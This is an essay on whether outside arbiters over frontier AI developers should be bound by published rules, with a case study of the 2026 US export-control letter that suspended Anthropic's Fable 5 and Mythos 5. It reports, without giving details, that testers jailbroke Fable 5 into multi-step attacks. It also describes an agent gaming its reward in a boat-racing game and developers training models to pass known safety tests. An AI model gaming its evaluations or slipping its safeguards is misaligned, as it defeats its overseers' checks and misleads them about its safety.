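# Independent arbiters over AI developers: should they be bound by published rules?

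## What an arbiter over AI developers would do

An arbiter over AI developers is an outside body that can decide whether a developer has broken a rule, impose a consequence, or both. "Developers" here means companies that train advanced AI models, and "frontier developers" means those that train the most capable ones. An arbiter could be a government agency, a court, a licensed private auditor or an international council. Calls for such a body grew much louder in the summer of 2026. They raise the old question of whether those with power over others should follow rules they published beforehand or judge each case on its merits.

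### Why developers and the public want an outside check

Some of the calls come from the developers' own staff. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two developers would both rather slow down together than race. Each still races, because whichever one slows down alone loses the market to the other. A promise to slow down doesn't change this if the rival can't check whether it is being kept. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI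 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the companies want a neutral, government-backed check that can confirm a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

Developers could try to arrange this among themselves. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme for frontier developers, includes a version in which a single auditor tests several companies' models and all of them pause if any model fails. US antitrust law may prohibit a joint pause, because it is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. According to a Lawfare article, a court that classed it as a restriction of output would hold it illegal per se, meaning without weighing its benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

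The public cannot look inside AI companies at all. Many details of how a developer tests and protects its models are confidential for good reason, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, and they take expertise to interpret. When developers do let outsiders in, it is usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A reader of the published report therefore cannot tell whether someone softened a bad finding. Developers' own reports do not fill the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates unverified self-reporting as highly feasible within a year but says it provides "very little confidence on its own".

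A trusted third party, meaning someone whom two sides accept for a particular task although they do not trust each other, could help with both problems. Financial auditors, for example, read a company's private books and publish a conclusion that investors can rely on. An AI developer would have to trust an auditor to keep its secrets, and the public would have to trust the auditor not to shade its findings to please the developer. Such trust is harder to establish between rival states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect states to believe more readily in a third party's good faith than in that of a rival's inspectors, but they note that such a body takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major power. One compromise they mention is a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

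### Four separate jobs

The word "arbiter" covers four jobs: writing rules, finding facts, enforcing and adjudicating.

Writing rules means deciding what developers must do, such as notifying a government before any training run above a certain size. The rules need not come from a government. Another Lawfare article cites American finance, where the industry governs itself through bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, whose binding rules the government approves and can modify. The Frontier Model Forum coordinates risk management among its member AI companies, but it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

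Finding facts means establishing what a developer did. Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators", outside staff with access much like an employee's, and cites as a precedent the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which these evaluators check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to.

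Enforcement means imposing a consequence, such as a suspension, a fine or the loss of chips. In 2026, US export controls caused Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks.

Adjudication means deciding a dispute about facts or rules after hearing the parties. For example, an adjudicator might decide whether inspectors overstated the size of a developer's training run, as the developer claims. Adjudication is called arbitration when the parties have agreed to obey a private tribunal.

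One institution can do several of these jobs by assigning them to separate bodies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), a technical body finds the facts and a council adjudicates. Possible penalties include the surrender of AI hardware. Other designs leave out some of these jobs. An evaluator without enforcement power, for example, can only report that a model is dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides international AI agreements into rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical checks such as chip tracking. It examines only the technical checks, leaving to later research who would run the system and what would trigger a response to a violation.

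### Compute as a lever

An enforcer needs something it can withhold, and for AI the obvious candidate is compute, which means specialised chips and the calculations that run on them. Nobody can train or operate an advanced model without it. Compute control is the power to limit, monitor or withdraw compute.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons why compute suits the purpose. Frontier training requires it. Large installations are hard to hide. Chips are physical, so a supplier can refuse them to a particular customer, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Inspectors can count chips and measure their output. Very few firms are involved, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, further up the supply chain, only ASML makes the lithography machines that the newest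 chips require, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear trade. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between 1 and 3.

The UN board sketches how an arbiter might use access to computing capacity to enforce its rules. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computing capacity would check for this notification before granting large-scale access. A developer that skipped the procedure would be refused access, which could prevent the training run from starting. Belfield would apply the same logic to countries, barring states that lack a certified system of regulation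 from importing advanced chips.

The lever does not work on undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can still find most installations of about 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), which draw about 10 megawatts, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. This estimate is based on one piece of open research and assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the installation.

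### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold sets the amount of compute at which a rule applies, usually in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the figure for a training run is the total number of them. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Some proposals also cap speed, in FLOP per second, which limits how quickly a training run can reach the threshold. One proposal by Anthony Aguirre, listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and computing clusters faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster running at the maximum permitted speed would need 10⁷ seconds to reach the limit on training runs, so inspectors would have nearly four months to notice.

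Regulators care most about what a model can do. Belfield grants that a rule about dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release. They know roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins, so compute serves as a rough proxy. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed agreements that would forbid training above a specific compute total, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

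Proposals differ even on whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Belfield, writing when 10²⁶ FLOP was emerging as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny, expected it to rise so that it would continue to cover only a handful of the largest systems, which keeps the burden on industry small. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that it must fall to keep covering dangerous systems, because better algorithms produce the same capabilities from less compute. Either way, a number fixed in a statute goes out of date, so it matters a good deal who may change it and by what procedure.

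### Publishing a rule and being bound by it

Published rules are standards and procedures that a body makes public before it applies them. Publishing them does not by itself oblige the body to follow them. For example, a regulator might announce that it examines training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but add that it may examine smaller ones whenever it sees fit. Developers would know its usual practice but could not hold the regulator to it. The regulator would keep its discretion, which is the freedom to decide a case without a rule that fixes the answer.

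Officials may also work under a confidential directive that leaves them no discretion. Their decisions are then consistent, and anyone who has read the directive can predict them. The developer subject to a decision has not read it, so it cannot prepare and will struggle to show afterwards that the officials departed from their instructions.

An arbiter can give up discretion through pre-commitment, which means binding itself in advance to a response in a form it cannot easily change later. How much discretion this removes depends on the wording. A duty to act against "unreasonable risk" can be public and fully binding and still leave almost all the judgment to the person who applies it, while a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves little to dispute except the measurement.

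An arbiter can publish its rules without publishing every test, just as schools publish a syllabus but keep the exam secret. Baker and colleagues write that openness about technical checks lets outsiders probe them for weaknesses and builds mutual trust, but can also help a developer learn to cheat.

### Six questions for every case

Orders, statutes, private panels and treaties look very different on paper. The same six questions, put to each, make them comparable.

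1. Who writes the rules, and are they public?
2. Who finds the facts? It may be the developer itself, an evaluator whom the developer has invited in, or an inspector with a legal right of entry.
3. Who gives the order? The person who knows most about a model may have no authority over it.
4. Who hears the challenge, and how soon? A developer with a suspended model gains little from a ruling that arrives after the model is obsolete.
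5. What happens if the arbiter breaks its own rules? In judicial review a court examines whether an official body acted lawfully, and it may cancel the decision. A private panel or an international council may answer to no court.
6. Who appoints the arbiter, who pays it, and who can remove it?

Drafters can easily overlook the fourth question. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) warns that an order can establish oversight but leave the route for complaints to a later instrument. It recommends asking a fixed set of public questions about every AI bill, order or agreement before its adoption.

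The sixth concerns independence, both from politicians and from the industry. Capture occurs when a regulator or verifier comes to serve the companies it oversees, and money is one cause. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe a waiting period when moving between industry and audit work, and find income that depends less on the companies they audit. Independence from government depends as much on law as on practice. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scoring scheme for AI policies, gives its top description only to an oversight body with statutory independence and its own powers to make rules, investigate and enforce. The European Union's AI Office falls short of that. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) finds that the Office's tasks give it some operational discretion in practice, but that it lacks formal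 institutional independence.

A good arrangement for one kind of body can be a poor one for another. Mashaw, in *Accountability and Institutional Design*, observes that much of the disagreement over accountability is really about what particular institutions are for. Developers might reasonably choose and pay an evaluator who only advises them, but few people would accept the same arrangement for a judge.

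### Who holds these powers in December 2026

No single body does all four jobs for the whole industry. The US government has shown that it can keep a frontier model off the market, though Nolan said its interventions in the early summer of 2026 came with few rules and little transparency. In the European Union, the AI Office is responsible for enforcing the law on general-purpose models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds outside auditors but no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and that the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports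 that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and calls for legislation on audits and embedded evaluators. Courts can review an agency's orders or decide whether a pause among competitors was legal, but usually only after someone has brought a case.

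## Binding rules or free judgment: the arguments

The founders of an arbiter can bind it to published rules, leave it free to judge each case, or do something in between. Legal philosophers have defended binding rules mainly because they treat the people who live under them fairly. Economists add that people behave differently when they expect an authority to carry out its threats. The case for discretion is largely that rules become less effective as technology changes and companies learn to get around them.

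### What the rule of law requires

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller used the story of Rex, an inept king who fails to make law in eight ways, to explain what making law requires. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008), a blog post, lists the failures. Rex may decide every issue ad hoc, hide his rules from the people who must follow them, or legislate retroactively. His rules may be unintelligible, contradict one another or demand the impossible. He may change them so often that nobody can keep up, or announce one thing and do another. To avoid these failures, rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, practicable and stable, and officials should follow them.

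An arbiter over AI developers could fail in any of these ways. For example, requiring developers to prove that a model can never cause harm would demand the impossible, since no set of tests covers every use. The last requirement, that officials follow the published rules, is what makes those rules binding.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz accepted that government cannot work without orders aimed at particular people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), he wanted "open and relatively stable general rules" to guide such orders. An order suspending one company's model could meet this test if a published rule already set out who may issue it and on what grounds. Raz also wanted courts to be independent and accessible. The encyclopedia also lists procedural requirements from other writers: an impartial hearing, a lawyer, a chance to question the evidence,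 and reasons that address the parties' arguments.

Much of the value of binding rules is that they help developers plan. A developer commits months of work and a lot of money to a training run before it knows whether it may release the result. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine the legal risks of a US system in which developers need approval to release a model. They advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

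Fuller also argued on moral grounds that judging people by unpublished or retroactive rules shows indifference to their ability to run their own lives. This argument carries less weight for a company than for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that the liberty of states under international law matters less than that of individuals.

The public also has an interest in how an arbiter decides. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people judge power not only by its results but also by whether those who hold it follow recognised rules, act for reasons people can understand, and can be challenged. Abiri is writing about AI systems that rank speech or sort applicants, and recommends public rulebooks, records of every change, written reasons, and impartial review of decisions with published deadlines. The argument applies at least as well to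 an arbiter that could order the shutdown of a model used by millions of people.

A rule can meet all these requirements and be unwise. Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which serves good and bad purposes equally well. An arbiter could publish a clear rule, apply it faithfully and still suspend harmless models while allowing dangerous ones.

### Why a free arbiter may not carry out its threat

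Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even competent, well-meaning officials can do better by binding themselves to rules. In their model, policymakers share the public's aims and know exactly what their actions will do. Discretion can still produce worse results because people predict those actions and adjust to them in advance.

Their example is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build houses. Once houses are there, though, the government's best option is to pay for dams and levees. People expect this, so they build there, and army engineers then build the dams and levees. If people had known that the government would never build the dams, they would have stayed away.

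In the mathematical version, a policymaker makes a later choice, π₂, after people have made an earlier one, x₁. A policymaker who waits until the time comes treats x₁ as settled. But x₁ depended partly on what people expected π₂ to be. Writing S for the welfare of society, the policymaker has left out the term

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (dS/dx₁)

The left factor is how much people's earlier choices respond to the policy they expect. The right factor is how much that response matters to society, including through its effect on people's later choices. Discretion gives the best result only if either factor is zero. Neither is likely to be zero for AI developers, because they watch regulators closely and their early decisions about safety matter a great deal.

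An invented example shows how this could work for an AI arbiter. A developer can make its model safe by spending 10 on safeguards, and without them the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model is suspended after release, the developer loses 40 in business and the public loses 15 in services. If it is left running, the public suffers 12 in harm. An arbiter that is free to choose after release leaves the model running, because suspending it would hurt the public more. The developer expects this and skips the safeguards. If the arbiter is bound to suspend every unsafe model, the developer spends 10 on safeguards to avoid losing 40, so the arbiter never has to suspend the model.

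| | Cost to developer | Cost to public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter free to choose after release | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Arbiter bound to suspend | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The free arbiter has made no mistake, because leaving the model running leads to the smaller loss at the moment of decision. Its advantage looks even larger if the arbiter also counts the developer's 40.

An arbiter free to use its own judgment might get the same result. Safeguards cost the developer 10 and a suspension would lose it 40, so it will adopt safeguards as long as it puts the chance of suspension above one in four. The arbiter could therefore suspend the first unsafe model to earn a reputation for toughness. That leaves the public 3 worse off than leaving the model alone would, but 12 better off each time a later developer takes the warning seriously. An arbiter who expects to leave office soon has little reason to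 build such a reputation.

The example also depends heavily on the safeguards working. Suppose they fail at random in some fraction *q* of cases, and the bound arbiter must then suspend the model although the developer did everything right. Each such suspension causes a total loss of 55, so the expected total loss under the rule is 10 + 55*q*. That is below 12 only if the safeguards fail less than about 4% of the time. The public alone still gains from the rule as long as the safeguards work more than a quarter of the time, but developers bear heavy losses. The arithmetic is the same if the safeguards work but the arbiter wrongly finds the model unsafe, so the value of a duty to suspend also depends on accurate fact-finding.

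Kydland and Prescott mention that a ban on building would also have kept houses off the flood plain. The counterpart for AI is approval before release, and Mark and Scher cite aircraft certification and drug licensing as templates. The public loses less when an arbiter refuses a model nobody uses yet than when it withdraws one people rely on, so the arbiter has less reason to relent. Customers waiting for a promised model may still pressure the arbiter.

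### Rules that miss their purpose

A binding rule has to refer to something officials can check, which is often only a proxy for what they care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on law and emerging technology, describes how rules go wrong when a proxy stops tracking the rule's purpose. It starts with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's imaginary rule against vehicles in a park. If the aim is to keep out diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. It would be underinclusive as a way to keep out loud music, because people can still carry in speakers.

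Rules that are too narrow invite evasion. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never technically in orbit. It could strike the United States from space while avoiding the American early warning system. The two countries did not agree on a better-worded ban until 1979.

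People can escape a rule without looking for a loophole. In 1992 the US Congress required makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties, expecting digital tape to become a household standard. The law's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the device fell outside the law because it copied only from hard drives. The judges acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

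Overinclusive rules can also fail to restrain an arbiter. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break a website's terms of service, which would make criminals of hundreds of millions of Americans. Prosecutors cannot charge them all, so they choose whom to charge. Courts eventually narrowed the law, and one warned of "arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". An AI rule that nearly every developer breaks would likewise let the arbiter choose its targets, however precise the wording.

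Compute thresholds are also proxies, and a second invented example shows how quickly one could fail. Suppose a law covers training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third every year. After *t* years, matching a model trained at the threshold in the first year takes 10²⁶/3ᵗ FLOP. That is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁴, a twenty-seventh of the threshold, after three. A developer who stays just below the threshold after three years can build a model that would have taken nearly 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. If chips also get cheaper, companies with large but harmless models will cross the threshold, so the rule will be both underinclusive and overinclusive.

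*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and writing each rule's purpose into its text. Frequent review may be hard. Mark and Scher count the procedural constraints on US agencies' rulemaking among the largest obstacles to approving AI models in advance, because rulemaking moves much more slowly than AI. A statement of purpose helps an adjudicator decide unclear cases, but if the adjudicator may also use it to override a clear numerical rule, developers can no longer rely on that rule.

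Following the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, the article grants that proxies can be useful. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some fast driving is safe and some slow driving is not.

### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard, such as "drive safely", its content afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to work out the answer in advance. Standards take more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to guess at the answer, and an adjudicator then has to work it out for each dispute. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can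 easily find out what it requires.

A rule is worth drafting when people will use it often. Frontier AI may produce few repeat disputes, because there are only a few frontier developers and each new model raises problems that earlier ones did not. But a developer's staff would consult a safety rule many times during a single project without any case reaching the arbiter, so counting disputes would understate how much the rule is used. A standard of "reasonable" care also gives a developer a reason to exaggerate what a safeguard costs, which it knows far better than the arbiter does.

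Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, so a rule can be complicated and a standard can be simple. An arbiter that dislikes using a compute threshold alone could therefore write a rule that combines compute with test results and lists exemptions, and still settle its content before anyone trains a model.

This reasoning supports rules most strongly for the procedural parts of an arbiter's work. Deadlines, notice and appeals come up in every case, and the rules for them need little revision when AI improves. What counts as a dangerous capability changes much faster, so a standard is easier to defend there.

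### Keeping test items secret

The problem of proxies is especially serious for published tests. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for its place in the race. The agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting power-ups and crashing into other boats, and did not finish the race. A developer that knows the exact questions in a safety test can similarly train a model to pass the test without making it safer.

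The apparent conflict between secrecy and Fuller's demand for publicity is partly avoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws both place duties on citizens and instruct officials on what to do when citizens fail in those duties. The instructions can work even if the public doesn't know them, but nobody can follow a duty that is kept secret from them. The encyclopedia nonetheless says that people should have notice of any basis on which officials may hold them to account.

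For an AI arbiter, this suggests a distinction between the standard and the items used to test it. Suppose a published standard requires a model to refuse at least 99% of requests for help with making a biological weapon. The arbiter can keep the wording of the test requests secret, because a developer that meets the standard should pass on any fair sample. But it would have to publish the 99% threshold and the kind of request that counts, because otherwise it would be enforcing a secret rule.

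A developer that never sees the test questions is less able to challenge the result, because it cannot show that a question was ambiguous or had nothing to do with weapons. An adjudicator could let the developer's lawyers and a few experts examine the questions in confidence, or the arbiter could publish them after use. Published questions are useless for the next test, so the arbiter would have to keep paying for new ones, and it would use them up faster if developers appealed more often.

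### Departures with written reasons

An arbiter could also follow its rules by default and depart from them only when it publishes written reasons. This preserves what the administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis valued in discretion, the ability to do justice in the individual case. A court can check the reasons against the evidence, and developers can cite them in later cases. Over the years, the published reasons may come to work much like rules.

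Requiring the arbiter to write down its reasons does little to solve the problem Kydland and Prescott identified. In the first invented example, the arbiter that leaves an unsafe model running has an excellent reason, because suspension would do more harm to the public (15) than leaving the model alone (12). A court that reviewed the decision would find it sound, and the next developer would skip the safeguards too. To keep the threat of suspension credible, the rules would have to make some reasons inadmissible, such as the inconvenience to customers of losing a model. The arbiter would then have to suspend models in some cases where everyone involved could see that suspension did more harm than good.

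### Emergency powers that expire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to reconcile emergencies with the rule of law. A state can keep its ordinary safeguards in force, on the grounds that they are meant for emergencies. It can let officials be flexible at all times. Or it can write special rules for emergencies in advance. Machiavelli admired this last approach in the Roman republic's office of dictator, and many countries took it during the COVID-19 pandemic. The encyclopedia warns that these looser rules may spread into normal government.

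An expiry date is one protection against this, and a bill called the FRONTIER Act applies it to emergency orders against AI models. Officials must act and make their case again to keep a suspension in place. Without an expiry date, the developer has to go to court to get the suspension lifted.

Expiry weakens the threat, however. If the developer's loss of 40 builds up evenly over a full suspension, it loses only 10 under an order that lapses a quarter of the way through, the same as it would lose by adopting the safeguards. With a shorter order, it loses less by skipping the safeguards and waiting. The danger may also outlast the order. Allowing renewal solves both problems, but if officials renew orders routinely, the expiry date no longer protects anyone. A stricter version would let the arbiter act alone once and require a hearing before any extension.

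### Fixing in advance how rules may change

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple enough that everyone would notice a departure, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress pass rules for economic policy that take effect only after two years. The delay would keep officials from changing a rule to give in to a temptation of the moment. Rules built into chips could be even harder to change.

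A two-year delay would seriously weaken a compute threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a new threshold would be nine times too high on the day it took effect. A published formula that divides the threshold by three each year would avoid the delay. Developers would know the figure for every future year, and no official would have to decide it. The formula need not be exact to be an improvement. If efficiency quadrupled every year, a fixed threshold would be 64 times too high after three years, and the adjusted one only 2.4 times too high. If efficiency doubled every year, the adjusted threshold would be 3.4 times too low after three years, and would burden some developers unnecessarily.

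Formulas can update rules only for quantities that change smoothly. For everything else, someone must have the power to amend the rules, and that power can bring back the discretion they were meant to limit. An arbiter that can rewrite its own rules overnight is hardly bound by them, even if it applies the current version faithfully and, as Abiri recommends, keeps a public record of every change.

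The two invented examples suggest a compromise in which the arbiter could tighten its rules quickly but relax them only after a long delay. This would better protect it against both the temptation to be lenient after the fact and fixed rules that become too lenient with age. However, rules that were too strict would last longer, and developers could find the requirements changing halfway through a training run. Exempting runs already under way would prevent such mid-run changes, but it would also encourage developers to start their largest runs just before a stricter rule took effect.

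## Orders by private letter: US export controls on chips and on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department, which controls what American companies may send abroad, has come closest of any US body to acting as an emergency arbiter over AI. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a confidential letter that caused the company to shut down two models worldwide. It had used such letters for years to stop chip shipments.

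### How an "is informed" letter works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports through a published list. Each entry describes an item, often by its technical specifications, and the regulations set out which destinations require a licence. Exporters can look up a product before they sign a contract, and the same entry applies to every company that makes it.

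Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell a company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. The company may apply for the licence, so the letter is not formally a ban, but the company cannot export while it waits. The letter binds only that company, so competitors with an equivalent product can carry on selling.

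Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters typically concern particular customers in China, and a broader public rule often follows. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. This stopped the shipments while officials wrote general limits on advanced chips, which BIS published in October.

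### The H20 chip

The US government can use a letter to restrict a chip that complies with its published rules, as it did with Nvidia's H20. BIS tightened its limits on chips for China in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within them. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

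The restriction closed a gap in a published threshold faster than BIS could have rewritten the threshold. But obeying the published rule did not protect Nvidia, because BIS had kept its power to require more.

The government reversed itself just as informally. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales to China. Another chipmaker could not have predicted that figure from the regulations.

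In January 2026 Commerce returned to a published rule. It had previously presumed it would refuse licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's more powerful H200, but said it would now consider them case by case. The rule lists conditions, including independent testing of the chips in the United States and a cap on sales to China relative to US sales. Exporters can now see what an application must contain, although Commerce keeps its discretion over whether to grant a licence.

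### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the more advanced Mythos 5 to a limited group. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

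Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. According to a source close to the company, they gave no details in the first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no specifics of the security concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States.

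Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes complaints from allied countries. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and a European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

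Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It left the requirement for Fable 5 in place, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted them for both models and said it would begin restoring access the next day. The notice, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, gave no reason for the decision.

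Their influence probably reached beyond Anthropic. Also on 26 June, another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government. It said that, at the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It described this as a short-term step until there was a repeatable process. The developer was responding to a request, but Commerce had just shut down a competitor's models.

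### Two accounts of the same flaw

The administration blamed Anthropic's behaviour as much as its model. A senior official told Fox Business that experts at Amazon and five other companies had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. The official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, said that the White House had asked Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. Officials also complained that they could not reach him.

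Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The source close to the company said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

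Some evidence from outside the dispute supports the administration's concern. Xander Davies, who leads a team of testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, had written publicly on 9 June that his team broke Fable 5's safeguards for single questions within hours. After two more days, he wrote, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. Anthropic's statement said only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful tasks, and Davies claimed "substantial progress" towards one.

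The central question was factual. Mayer Brown, summarising public reports, describes a bypass that let users find previously unknown vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them, while Anthropic describes a model that reads some code and spots old bugs. A neutral tester could have checked by giving the same code and prompts to Fable 5 and its competitors and comparing the results. Instead, the government relied at least partly on a warning from Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report that SiliconANGLE cites. The official who signed the order serves at the President's pleasure and belonged to an administration that was already fighting Anthropic in court over another sanction.

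### Speed and secrecy

The letter let Commerce stop a model three days after its release. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, a month of hearings would have given attackers another month to use it. Secrecy also had a purpose, since anyone could have learned the technique from a public order that described it.

Officials could have kept both advantages while showing the jailbreak in confidence to engineers at Anthropic, the only company that could repair the model. Commerce could also have published its criteria without revealing the technique. The secrecy was brief in any case, because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

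Commerce acted within hours despite the great harm to users, so it did not confirm economists' main worry about an arbiter not bound by rules, which is that it will fail to carry out a threat that hurts the public. But a threat improves safety beforehand only if developers can tell what will trigger it. Another developer might conclude from Anthropic's experience that it should test its safeguards more thoroughly, which would make its models safer, or that it should be more deferential when the White House calls, which would not.

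Just Security urged Commerce to publish what the threat was, what steps would remove it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. It added that, without broader safety rules for AI, the department might have only one-off private directives to use. The FRONTIER Act would create an alternative by putting emergency orders under a published procedure.

### Whether access to a model is an export

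Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

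The order reached much further than that regulation's list of countries. A hospital in London, for example, lost access under a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about military-intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented. Commerce could not justify that reach just by replying that a Russian agent can pose as a British customer. The same is true of almost anything sold online, and if it were reason enough, the regulation would not need a list of countries.

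A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Export law covers sending an item abroad and "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that anyone would need to run a copy, stay on servers where the user cannot access them.

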